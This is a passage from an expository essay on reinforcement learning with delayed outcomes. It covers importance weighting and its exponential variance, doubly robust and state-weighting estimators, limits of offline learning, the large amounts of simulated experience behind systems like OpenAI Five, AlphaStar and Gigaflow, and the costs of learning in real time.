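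$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad E_{\pi}[G] = E_{\pi_0}[\,w\,G\,].$$

The estimate is unbiased provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

The difficulty arises because the ratios are multiplied together across decisions. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always picks a particular action in each state. About one in a million records with 20 decisions ($2^{20}$) would match the new policy. Each matching record gets a weight of about a million, and the rest get zero. If the firm decided at random each month for a year whether to offer the discount, one customer in 4,096 would match a given policy, so about 21 of the 86,400 customers in the earlier experiment would count.

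Much smaller policy changes also cause trouble. Suppose that at each step the old policy chose 50/50 between two actions and the new one chooses 60/40. The ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is $0.5\times(1.44+0.64) = 1.04$. Over $H$ steps, the average squared weight, called the second moment, is $1.04^H$. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old records by the second moment gives the number of records from the new policy that would be equally informative.

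| Decisions | Second moment, 60/40 | What a million records are worth | Second moment, always one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 960,000 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 456,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 50 | 20,000 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 365 | 1.6 million | less than 1 | about $10^{110}$ |

With 365 decisions, a typical record has a weight of about 0.0006, but the average weight is 1 because a few extremely rare records have huge weights. If the new policy chose 51/49 instead, the second moment of the weights would be only 1.16 after 365 decisions, so old records are still useful for judging very small changes to a policy.

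Old records are also useful for judging a single decision. If the firm wants to know the effect of a discount in month one, and plans to treat customers afterwards as it always has, the later ratios all equal 1, so only one ratio is left in the product however long the horizon. Later noise still makes the effect hard to detect, but the weights add little to that difficulty. More ratios remain in the product only when the firm wants to know the effect of the discount as the first move in a new plan, which is usually what a planning agent has to estimate.

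Two common refinements reduce the noise somewhat. Profit in month three can't depend on decisions in month four, so the firm can weight it by the first three ratios alone. The firm can also divide by the sum of the weights, which reduces noise but adds a little bias. If only one record matches, however, the estimate is just that customer's profit. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) note in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that the noise of such estimators still grows exponentially with the horizon in general.

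### Combining the weights with a model

Instead of reweighting, the firm could fit a model to its records and use it to predict the result of the new policy. The predictions would be far less noisy, but biased if the model is wrong, and the size of the bias is hard to judge from the records. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct it.

Suppose the firm wants to know the value of offering the discount to everyone, and its model predicts 82 euros for customers with the discount when the true value is 78. Half the old customers got the discount, and each of them has a weight of 2. The average correction is $0.5 \times 2 \times (78 - 82) = -4$ euros, which lowers the prediction from 82 to the correct 78. If the model had been right, the average correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. The estimate is therefore right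 on average if either the model or the weights are right.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this method from one decision to many. Their estimator works backward through each record:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[\,r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$, and $\hat V(s_t)$ and $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ are the model's predictions. The term $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the corrected estimate for the rest of the record. If the model predicts zero everywhere, the formula reduces to importance weighting with one ratio per step.

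A good model removes only the noise that comes from which actions the old policy happened to take. For the firm's single decision, importance weighting has a variance of about 27,700 per record, and the doubly robust version has about 21,600. Nearly all of what remains is the ordinary variation in customers' profits, which no model of average profits can remove. In a long record, that variation is multiplied by all the squared ratios up to the step where it occurs, so with the 60/40 policy, the variance from noise at step 100 is multiplied by about 50. Jiang and Li acknowledge that the variance can be large even with a perfect Q-function. They also proved a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators if we don't assume that the recorded state captures everything relevant from the past, and showed that their estimator can reach it in some cases. Getting below that limit requires further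 assumptions.

The firm must also use separate records to choose a policy and to evaluate it, because the winner's curse would otherwise inflate the chosen policy's score.

### Weighting states instead of whole records

Liu and colleagues avoid the product by asking a different question about each record. Rather than comparing how likely the two policies are to produce the whole sequence, they compare how often the policies visit each state. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, each recorded reward gets the weight

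$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}\times\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

The number of factors is two, whatever the horizon.

In one example, an agent walks around a circle. If the old policy steps clockwise 60% of the time and the new one steps counterclockwise 60% of the time, whole walks differ so much that their weights have a second moment of about 5 million after 100 steps. But each policy spends equal time at every point on the circle, so the ratio of visits is 1. The weight for each step is therefore either 1.5 or 0.67, with a second moment of 1.17 however long the walk is.

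On a circle, symmetry gives the ratio of visits. Usually the agent has to estimate it, and Liu and colleagues do this using the fact that, in the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. They look for state weights that make the reweighted arrivals in every recorded state match the reweighted visits to it. With many states they can't check each one separately, so they check this balance condition on a large family of test functions. The estimate may be poor if the family is too small.

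The method requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action, that the rules stay the same, and that the old policy visited every state the new one would visit. The requirement about states is the weak point for language-model agents. If the state includes the whole history, visiting a state means producing that exact history, so the ratio of visits equals the product of per-step probability ratios that the method was meant to avoid. The method helps only when many different histories lead to the same state.

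*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the ratios of visits with a value estimate, so that the result is accurate if either of them is. Tran and colleagues use this kind of estimator to measure the effect of a lasting treatment from a short experiment. They assume that treatment and no treatment both have some chance of occurring in every state, so a firm that changes its online service has to test the change on long-standing users as well as new ones. Their method allows conditions to change over time, as long as any change affects the treated and untreated groups equally.

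Estimating the Q-values for a treatment that lasts $T$ periods and then stops is awkward, so Tran and colleagues approximate it by a policy that treats at random with probability $1-\gamma^T$ in every period. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per month, a six-month discount becomes a 26% chance of a discount every month, forever. The two policies treat customers equally often when we use $\gamma$ to give later months less weight, but customers experience them differently, and the approximation could be poor if the order of treatments matters.

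### When good features and broad data are not enough

Most real problems have too many states to handle separately, so agents describe them by features, such as a customer's age, past spending and reading habits. A natural hope is that old records suffice if the features are good and the records cover them well. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that they may not. They assumed that every policy's Q-values are an exact weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the records cover all directions of the features as evenly as possible. With one decision, a modest number of records is then enough. With $H$ decisions, there are problems for which any method needs on the order of

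$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

The proof constructs such a problem. Each step has several ordinary states and one special state. The records contain only ordinary states, but the special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, so an agent can calculate its value from their values. With $d = 8$, the special state's value is twice that of an ordinary state. From an ordinary state, one of the two actions leads to the next step's special state. An agent working backward therefore doubles its estimate, along with any error in it, at every step.

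Over ten steps, the doubling gives a factor of 1,024. At the last step, the reward in ordinary states is +1 or −1 at random, with an average of either 0 or 1/1,024. The starting state, which is a special state, has a value of 0 if that average is 0, and a value of 1 if it is 1/1,024. To tell the two cases apart from old records, the agent has to detect an average of 1/1,024 in rewards of size 1, which takes about a million records of the last step. A single fresh attempt from the starting state would give the agent the answer, because special states lead only to special states and their rewards contain no noise.

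Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this problem. The treatment effect of entering is then either +0.5 or −0.5, and an agent that has only old records needs exponentially many of them to learn which.

This worst case was constructed to be hard, and most real problems are presumably easier. Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which the number of records needed stays manageable. The first is that the new policy leads to situations much like those in the records. They measure the mismatch at each step by a number $C_h$ of at least 1, and their limit on the squared error contains the product of these numbers. A mismatch of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a factor of nearly 14,000. The second condition is that whenever the agent moves a weighted sum of the features back by one step, the result is also exactly a weighted sum of the features.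 In the constructed problem, this is true of the correct values but not of slightly wrong ones.

The theorem may help explain why a billion recorded steps weren't enough in Park and colleagues' robot tasks, but those agents learned their own features, so it doesn't apply to them directly.

### Reasons that are missing from the records

All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. But real doctors, like the perfect doctor in the earlier simulation, often act on things they don't write down, such as how grey a patient looks. Researchers call this hidden confounding. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

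Records of human decisions also don't include the probability of each choice. To compute the ratios, someone has to estimate how likely the doctor was to choose each dose, and errors in these estimates multiply across steps, as the ratios do. If a model overstates the probability of each recorded choice by 10%, the weight of an 18-step record is too small by a factor of 5.6.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) examined how serious these problems are in a popular application, using hospital records to learn how to treat sepsis. Earlier studies had divided each patient's stay into up to 18 four-hour periods. In each period, doctors chose among five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 25 combinations. The outcome was whether the patient died within 90 days.

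Spear and colleagues trained a model to predict the doctors' choices and computed weights from it. They then checked the weights by testing whether groups of patients who got different treatments had similar recorded characteristics after weighting, as they would in a randomized trial. This check is common in medical statistics but rare in AI research.

Weighting did not make the groups similar enough by the usual standard. In the test data, it made them more alike for only the first two periods. When Spear and colleagues considered fluids alone, which left five options instead of 25, it helped for four periods. The weights for later periods became so extreme that some calculations exceeded the largest number the computer could store.

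The usual remedies for extreme weights made the check misleading. When the weights were capped, weighting seemed to help throughout the 18 periods. Late in a stay, however, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so all records count equally and the check gives about the same result as it would without weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights had a similar effect because few patients share any long sequence of doses, with 15,625 sequences already possible after three periods.

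Spear and colleagues conclude that existing studies of this kind can't be considered statistically robust. That seems right, but their check can't show that hidden confounding is the reason. Correct weights balance the recorded characteristics even when an unrecorded one influenced the doctors' choices, so an imbalance points first to a poor model of those choices or to too few records. After the first period, the check also counts differences caused by the treatment as imbalance. Early doses change a patient's condition, so if the drugs work, patients on different doses should look different by the twelfth hour.

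The subscription firm can avoid these problems if its own agent chooses discounts partly at random and stores the probability of each choice, along with everything it based the choice on. The firm can then compute the ratios exactly, though it still has to multiply them together.

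## Why agents need so much simulated experience

Suppose the subscription firm had a simulator that took a new customer's details and played out her next twelve months in a fraction of a second. The firm could see a year's profit without waiting a year, follow thousands of simulated customers at once, and return the same customer to her first day to try the other action.

Only running a simulation faster shortens the wait for a late outcome. Running more copies in parallel produces more results per hour, but the first result still takes as long as one run. Still, some of the largest training projects have relied almost entirely on parallel copies. One of them produced OpenAI Five, an agent that learned the team video game Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) ran its training games at about half the normal speed because the same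 machines could then run slightly more than twice as many. A game could take two hours, so if the agent had learned only from complete games played with its latest policy, it could have updated that policy only once every two hours. Instead, it learned from stretches of 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of play, and used a critic to estimate the reward from the rest of the game.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator that produces experience 360,000 times faster than real time. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. That rate is the combined total for millions of simulated drivers, so the simulation of each driver runs slower than real time.

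### Running the same customer twice

With a simulator, the firm can observe both of a customer's potential outcomes. It can save her state at sign-up, run the year with the discount, then restore the saved state and run the year without it. If both runs use the same random events, such as a pay rise in month two and an illness in month five, most of the noise cancels when the firm subtracts one result from the other. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers.

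If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}[Y(1)-Y(0)] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The number of pairs the firm needs is therefore the earlier sample size, 43,200 per group, multiplied by $1-\rho$.

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43,200 |
| 0.5 | 21,600 |
| 0.9 | 4,320 |
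| 0.99 | 432 |
| 0.999 | 43 |

At a correlation of 0.99, 864 simulated years give as precise an estimate of the treatment effect as 86,400 real customers. This is close to measuring the effect directly, although only the effect in the simulator.

If paired runs share a single list of random numbers, a customer who cancels early in one run uses fewer of them, and every later event in that run changes. Using a separate list for each type of event avoids this, but the correlation between the runs may still fall as they diverge. A Dota 2 character who turns left instead of right may meet different opponents a minute later, and from then on the same random numbers decide different fights. Pairing therefore helps less when an action changes most of what follows, which is more likely over a long horizon.

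Language-model agents can benefit from saved states too. GiGPO, described earlier, has to search for attempts that happen to pass through the same state. A developer who can copy the whole working environment could create such attempts on purpose, for example by saving a software project after step 200 and letting the agent continue ten times after one edit and ten times after another. This removes the noise from the first 200 steps. The agent's later choices still add noise, and sharing random numbers between runs does little to reduce it, because one different word can change all the text that follows.

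AlphaZero is a program that learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Before each move in training, it searches for a good move by running 800 simulations from the current position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It tries promising moves in these simulations and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaZero then trains the network to prefer the moves that the search favored. An 80-move game thus provides 80 training targets for individual moves, as well as the final result.

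### Thousands of years of practice

The table gives the totals for five well-known systems. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for the robot hand and the total for OpenAI Five. The figures for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, are for the version in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

| System | Simulated experience | Training time | Decisions per episode |
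|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million games | 9 hours | about 80 |
| AlphaStar | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | thousands |
| OpenAI Five | 40,000 years | 180 days, spread over ten months | about 20,000 |
| Robot hand | 13,000 years | several months | up to 800 for each turn or flip of the cube |
| Gigaflow driver | 9,500 years | under 10 days | about 600 per kilometre |

At an hour per game, AlphaZero's 44 million games would take about 5,000 years. Someone who played Dota 2 eight hours a day for ten years would have just over three years of experience.

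A later version of AlphaStar, which reached the game's top league, trained twelve agents together for 44 days. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, used every step twice, and acted every 0.37 seconds on average. That works out to roughly 1,100 years of play per agent.

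The total experience reported for OpenAI Five overstates what the task required, because the developers kept changing the agent and the game changed too. Berner and colleagues also trained a new agent from scratch on the final version. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and the new agent beat the original in more than 98% of games. If experience shrank in proportion to computing power, the new agent still trained on about 8,000 years of play.

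With this much experience, agents did learn effects that arrive late. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent whose discount factor gave it a horizon of about three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons. It won more often as they lengthened the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes or several thousand decisions, though the gains got smaller towards the end. AlphaStar used no discounting and learned from whether it won or lost, though it also got extra rewards for following strategies from human games.

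### Where the experience goes

Suppose an action in Dota 2 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. By the sample-size rule, detecting this from final results alone takes 4 million games with the action and 4 million without it. OpenAI Five didn't need that many games for every action, because its network treats similar situations alike and its critic removes much of the later noise. It also got intermediate rewards, such as for collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these rewards important for successful training.

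The final results of the games also carry little information. At 45 minutes per game, 40,000 years of play is about 470 million games. The agent played against itself, so most games were close and each result could provide nearly one bit. That gives an upper limit of about 470 million bits, or 3 bits for each of the network's roughly 159 million parameters.

Most of this experience was useful only briefly. In small experiments early in training, learning slowed considerably when the data came from a policy about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes. Using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times may have prevented the agent from becoming competent. OpenAI Five therefore used each piece of data about once, then discarded it. AlphaStar could use its data twice, so the limit varies by method.

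Running more copies also saves time but uses more total experience. When Berner and colleagues made each update from eight times as much data, the agent needed 40% as many updates to reach the same skill early in training, but it used about 3.2 times as much experience.

Most driving experience is routine. On a straight road between junctions, the critic can usually predict what will happen, so the estimated advantages are close to zero and the agent learns almost nothing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of their data. They could afford to because a million simulated kilometres cost less than $5, which puts the whole run of 1.6 billion kilometres at less than $8,000.

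### How much comes from starting with no knowledge

The clearest evidence on prior knowledge comes from AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. At ten minutes each, those games add up to only about 18 years of play, but the imitating agent ranked above 84% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues then tested how much the human games helped, using ten billion training steps on one map. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

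| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent couldn't even match the very easy opponent. Learning to use aircraft, for example, takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and an agent that tries actions at random is very unlikely to find it. An agent that already fights well with ground forces also does worse at first when it tries aircraft. More training might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

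In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion program at the time, after four hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Human knowledge seems to matter most where an agent can't succeed by chance.

The Gigaflow drivers also started from nothing, but little of their training went into the basics. After a billion steps, a thousandth of the full run, they could drive forward and avoid collisions. They needed 10 to 100 billion steps to merge reliably out of a blocked lane, and the full trillion to handle a road closure that forced three streams of traffic into one every time. A human learner would have a head start on the first billion steps, which took the equivalent of nearly ten years, but the other 99.9%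 of the experience went into handling harder and rarer situations.

### Learning the simulator itself

Chess has exact rules, so a programmer can write a perfect simulator for it. When nobody can write down the rules, an agent can learn a simulator, called a world model, from its own experience. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens. A network learns from these records to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The agent then practises in this simulated environment, returns to the real one to collect more data, and repeats the cycle.

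EfficientZero, which followed AlphaZero by a few years, searches through the predictions of such a model. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel says it would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had only two hours of real play. EfficientZero uses far less real experience than earlier agents, but it goes through dozens of simulated steps for every real one.

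DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from recorded moments, runs its policy for 15 steps inside a learned model of its environment, and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned from a fixed set of recordings and never practised in the real game. It obtained a diamond in a small share of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

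A language model can simulate the environment for another language model. In DreamGym, a system from 2025, the simulating model receives the agent's action and writes a plausible next web page or message, along with a reward. Its developers reported that agents trained only on this simulated experience could match agents trained by GRPO or PPO in the real environments. Developers can therefore train agents for websites that they can't easily copy or reset. But the model may write a confirmation page for an order that the real shop would have refused, and the agent would then learn to place such orders.

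A world model can't supply information that its records lack. If the subscription firm has followed customers for only one month, it can chain twelve predicted months together, but only by assuming that month eight works like month one.

### Small errors over a long run

A model's wrong predictions compound over a run, just as an agent's mistakes do. If 0.1% of its predictions are wrong, a 15-step run has a 98.5% chance of being entirely correct, but a 20,000-step run, the length of a Dota 2 game, has a chance of about two in a billion.

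The predicted return can go wrong even faster. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. By step $k$ the run has gone wrong with probability at most $k\varepsilon$, so the error in the expected total is at most

$$\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+H) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this limit is 0.12 for 15 steps and about 500 for 1,000 steps. These are worst-case figures, and many wrong predictions don't matter. For instance, predicting the wrong colour for a passing car may not affect the agent's route.

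Short runs like DreamerV3's keep these errors small. But the agent has to rely on the critic's estimates for any effect that arrives after step 15, and those estimates can also accumulate errors, as in the earlier chain of states.

A policy trained inside a model also tends to exploit the model's errors. If an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 euros, the best-looking plan will seem about 32 euros better than it is. This is the winner's curse again, and searching through more plans makes it worse.

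In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. In the most predictable version of the copy, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing, and it survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game, the same policy survived for an average of 193 steps, slightly fewer than a policy of random actions. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the copy more random, the agent survived for fewer steps in training (918) but more in the real game (1,092).

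Averaging over many predictions can also reduce the effect of errors. Silver and colleagues argue that the errors in AlphaZero's evaluations tend to cancel because its search averages over many positions. Traditional chess programs follow the single best line, which can carry the largest error back to the current move.

In the robot-hand project, Akkaya and colleagues tried to make the policy work across many versions of the simulator. The simulated and real fingers moved differently in response to the same commands, so they first measured the real hand and adjusted the simulation to match it more closely. During training, they varied friction, gravity, delays and many other properties. Their algorithm set one property to the edge of its current range, tested the policy there, and widened the range if the policy did well enough or narrowed it if it did badly. The policy had a memory, so during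 an attempt it could adjust to the hand it was controlling.

With this method, a policy trained only in simulation solved a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand. A separate program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to manipulate the cube. The method protects against errors in the properties that the developers vary. Akkaya and colleagues also used random networks to disturb the simulation, in order to cover effects they hadn't thought of, but these disturbances can't represent every difference between a simulator and the world.

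### Copies of everyday software

Developers now build practice versions of ordinary software for agents that work on computers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies sell such environments to AI laboratories. A copy of a single website often costs about 20,000 dollars, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Other companies have built versions of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. Developers can combine these so that an agent working on a program gets a message halfway through asking for a different feature.

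Programming tasks need less simulation, because the real code runs inside a container, a sealed package of the code and everything needed to run it. Kourabi and Patel describe one project, SWE-rebench, that turns changes programmers have already made into tasks. It started with 450,000 proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each suitable change, a language model writes installation instructions, and SWE-rebench then runs the code's tests before and after the change. A change becomes a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterward, and nothing that worked before breaks. About 21,000 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes.

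A related project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each codebase by inserting bugs and keeping those that break a test. Some laboratories can run more than 10,000 such environments at once. Each agent gets an identical copy, which wouldn't be possible on a live shopping site that blocks automated visitors.

These environments give results within minutes or hours, and they test only what the builder included. A simulated shop can show whether an order went through, but not whether the customer comes back next year. The tests for a bug fix can pass even if the new code makes the project harder to maintain.

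### Other people, markets and institutions

Driving shows how hard it is to simulate other people, even over a few seconds. In the Gigaflow simulator, the trained drivers averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, but all the other road users followed the same policy, with settings that put safety first. Although the drivers had never seen human data, they also beat agents built specifically for benchmarks based on recorded human traffic when tested on those benchmarks. On one of these, the driver had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the driver's fault. Most of the others came from faults in the test, such as simulated cars swerving into the driver or scenes that began with a collision.

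The Gigaflow paper acknowledges that all its work took place in simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained against copies of themselves may behave in ways people don't expect and fail to coordinate with them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but fell short of Gigaflow's performance.

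Fast simulators also tend to leave out real-world detail. *Pictura* (2026) points out that agents in Gigaflow receive exact information about their surroundings that few real sensors could supply. Simulators that produce realistic camera images are too slow to give agents the same amount of practice. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries a compromise by using simplified images that a computer can draw quickly.

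The subscription firm's outcome depends on how customers react, and a small error in simulating those reactions can reverse the result. Suppose the simulator overstates the monthly retention rate of customers who got the discount by 0.5% of its true value. By month twelve, it has nearly 6% too many of them. If profit is spread evenly over the year, the simulator overstates it by about 2.2 euros per customer, so a discount that loses 2 euros per customer appears to make a small gain. Simulating more customers would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. For that, the firm needs data on real customers who got the discount and have had time to leave.

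Language models might supply better guesses about how people react. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's simulated answers predicted the effects found in 70 American survey experiments, with a correlation of 0.85. But those experiments only measured answers given during the survey. Predicting whether a price cut will make someone cancel ten months later is a different problem, and there are far fewer experiments to check those predictions against.

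People also change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their expectations. If the firm regularly offers discounts, customers may learn to wait for them, and competitors may cut their own prices. A trading program that profits on recorded prices may lose money in a real market, where its orders move the price and other traders react. In chess, by contrast, copies of the agent can stand in for opponents because the rules are fixed and one side's gain is the other's loss. Berner and colleagues limit their prediction to similar cases, suggesting that their methods can solve any game between two opposing teams if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

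Institutions are harder still, because there are few examples to learn from. A new pension system or a reform of the courts may have only a few dozen precedents, each of which took years to show its effects, under different laws and in a different economy. A developer can write a simulator for such a reform, but has very little evidence to check its predictions ten years out.

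## What changes when data can be produced only in real time

A subscription firm without a trustworthy simulator has to learn from real customers in real time. Following more customers at once makes the result more precise but doesn't make it available sooner. With 86,400 customers, the firm can detect a loss of 2 euros per customer, and with 86 million it could detect a loss of 6 cents. In both cases, the last monthly figure arrives twelve months after the customers join.

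The firm can tolerate the wait if it has only one question, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to wait repeatedly. In each learning round, the agent acts under its current policy, sees the results, and revises the policy. If the results take twelve months to arrive, 100 rounds take 100 years, however many customers take part.

Extra customers can sometimes replace extra rounds of testing. A firm with ten unrelated ideas can test them all in the same year on separate groups. This stops working when each idea builds on the one before. Suppose the firm plans 20 changes in a row, with two versions of each, and which version is better depends on the versions chosen earlier. Testing one change a year would take 20 years and about 1.7 million customers. Finishing in a single year would mean testing all $2^{20}$ combinations at once, which would take about 45 billion customers at 43,200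 per combination.

### A new group every month

The firm can start a new group of customers every month without waiting for earlier results, so after the first year it gets a result every month. If it revises its policy each time, it makes 100 revisions in a little over nine years. But each result comes from customers who joined twelve months earlier.

| Result arrives | Policy those customers got | Policy in use by then |
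|---|---|---|
| January, year two | original | original |
| February, year two | original | revision 1 |
| December, year two | original | revision 11 |
| January, year three | revision 1 | revision 12 |
| January, year four | revision 13 | revision 24 |

The firm makes twelve revisions before it learns how the first one turned out. The first revision's result shapes revision 13, whose result shapes revision 25, and so on. The firm therefore still learns from its own corrections only once a year, or nine times in nine years.

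Results from an old policy are called stale, and acting on them can do harm. Suppose the firm starts with a 20% discount, the best discount is 10%, and each result shows the gap between the discount customers received and the best one. After each result, the firm changes its current discount by half that gap. If results came immediately, the discount would go from 20% to 15%, then 12.5%, and settle near 10%. With the delay, all twelve results in year two come from customers who got 20% off, so the firm cuts the discount by 5 points each time. The discount reaches 10% after two months, but the cuts continue, and by December it has become a 40% surcharge.

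Smaller steps prevent this. If $g_k$ is the gap after revision $k$ and the firm closes a fraction $c$ of the gap it sees, then

$$g_{k+1} = g_k - c\,g_{k-11}.$$

The firm avoids overshooting only if $c$ is at most $11^{11}/12^{12}$, or about 3%. Since the twelve results all concern the same policy, it could also combine them into one precise correction, but then it would be back to revising the policy once a year.

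Stale data causes a second problem for policy gradients, because they estimate how to improve the policy that produced the data rather than the current one. Importance weighting can correct for this only while the two policies are similar. If the firm also makes monthly decisions about existing customers, each customer's year passes under twelve successive policies, so the profit from that customer isn't the result of any one policy.

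### A world that moves on

The effect may change while the firm waits for results. Suppose the discount's true effect drifts at random by about 1 euro a month. Over twelve months it typically moves by about 3.5 euros, more than the 2 euros the firm wants to detect. Adding customers would make the estimate of last year's effect more precise, but it wouldn't show how the effect has changed since then.

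This problem is worse for a small firm. If it signs up 7,200 customers a month, it needs a year to enrol 86,400 and another year to see the last results. By then, the average customer in the experiment will have joined about a year and a half earlier. The firm could stop enrolling sooner to get a more recent but noisier answer.

The firm also cannot reset a real experiment, so it loses the paired comparisons that made simulated customers so informative. It cannot always start the next experiment under the same conditions either, because customers and competitors may have reacted to the last one.

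### A thousand agents in one market

When many copies of an agent trade in the same real market, they affect each other's results, which copies in separate simulations don't. Suppose a trading agent finds a share that is 1% too cheap, and each agent's order raises the price by 0.01%. One agent acting alone gains about 1%. If 1,000 copies of it buy, the price rises by 10%. The first 100 still pay less than the share is worth, the other 900 pay more, and the average loss is about 4%. The developer would conclude that the trade loses money, even though a single agent would profit from it.

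Statisticians call it interference when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. A firm can limit interference by assigning whole cities to one policy or the other, if customers in different cities have little contact. A firm that does this in a country with 50 cities has 50 observations, even if it has millions of customers.

Agents too small to move the price still share the same news and the same market conditions. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ copies measure the average result only as precisely as

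$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth about ten, and a million copies are worth no more than that. Shared luck does cancel if half the copies follow one strategy and half follow another on the same day. But the comparison then shows which strategy was better on that day, and the developer needs many different days to find out whether the answer holds in general.

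### What robots learn in a few hours

Robots show how much an agent can learn in real time when results come quickly. Nobody can run a physical arm at a thousand times its normal speed, yet some robots now learn a task in under an hour. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the training times that recent projects reported. The systems in the table practised on real hardware after people had demonstrated each task 20 to 200 times.

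| System | Task | Time on the robot | What varied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | inserting a circuit board | 20 minutes | the arm, within 10 × 10 cm |
| ConRFT | inserting a wheel | 1 hour | the object, within 2 cm |
| HiL-SERL | clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | the object, within 4 cm and 10° |
| RL-100 | unscrewing | 8 hours | the object, within a 12.5 cm circle |
| RL-100 | folding a box | 15.3 hours | the object, within 75 × 55 cm |
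| RL-100 | juicing an orange | 31.5 hours | the object, within a 29 × 20 cm tray |

The projects count hours differently, so only large differences between their totals are meaningful. QT-Opt, an earlier system that learned to grasp objects, needed months of operating time across a fleet of robots.

These figures are far smaller than the 13,000 simulated years used to train the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, but the tasks are narrower and the robots start from human examples. The fastest systems also practised from a small range of starting positions. Ankile and colleagues tested HiL-SERL in simulation on a task in which a robot places a nut on a peg. It succeeded 94% of the time when the peg was fixed and the nut started within a narrow strip, and 2% of the time when both could start almost anywhere on the table.

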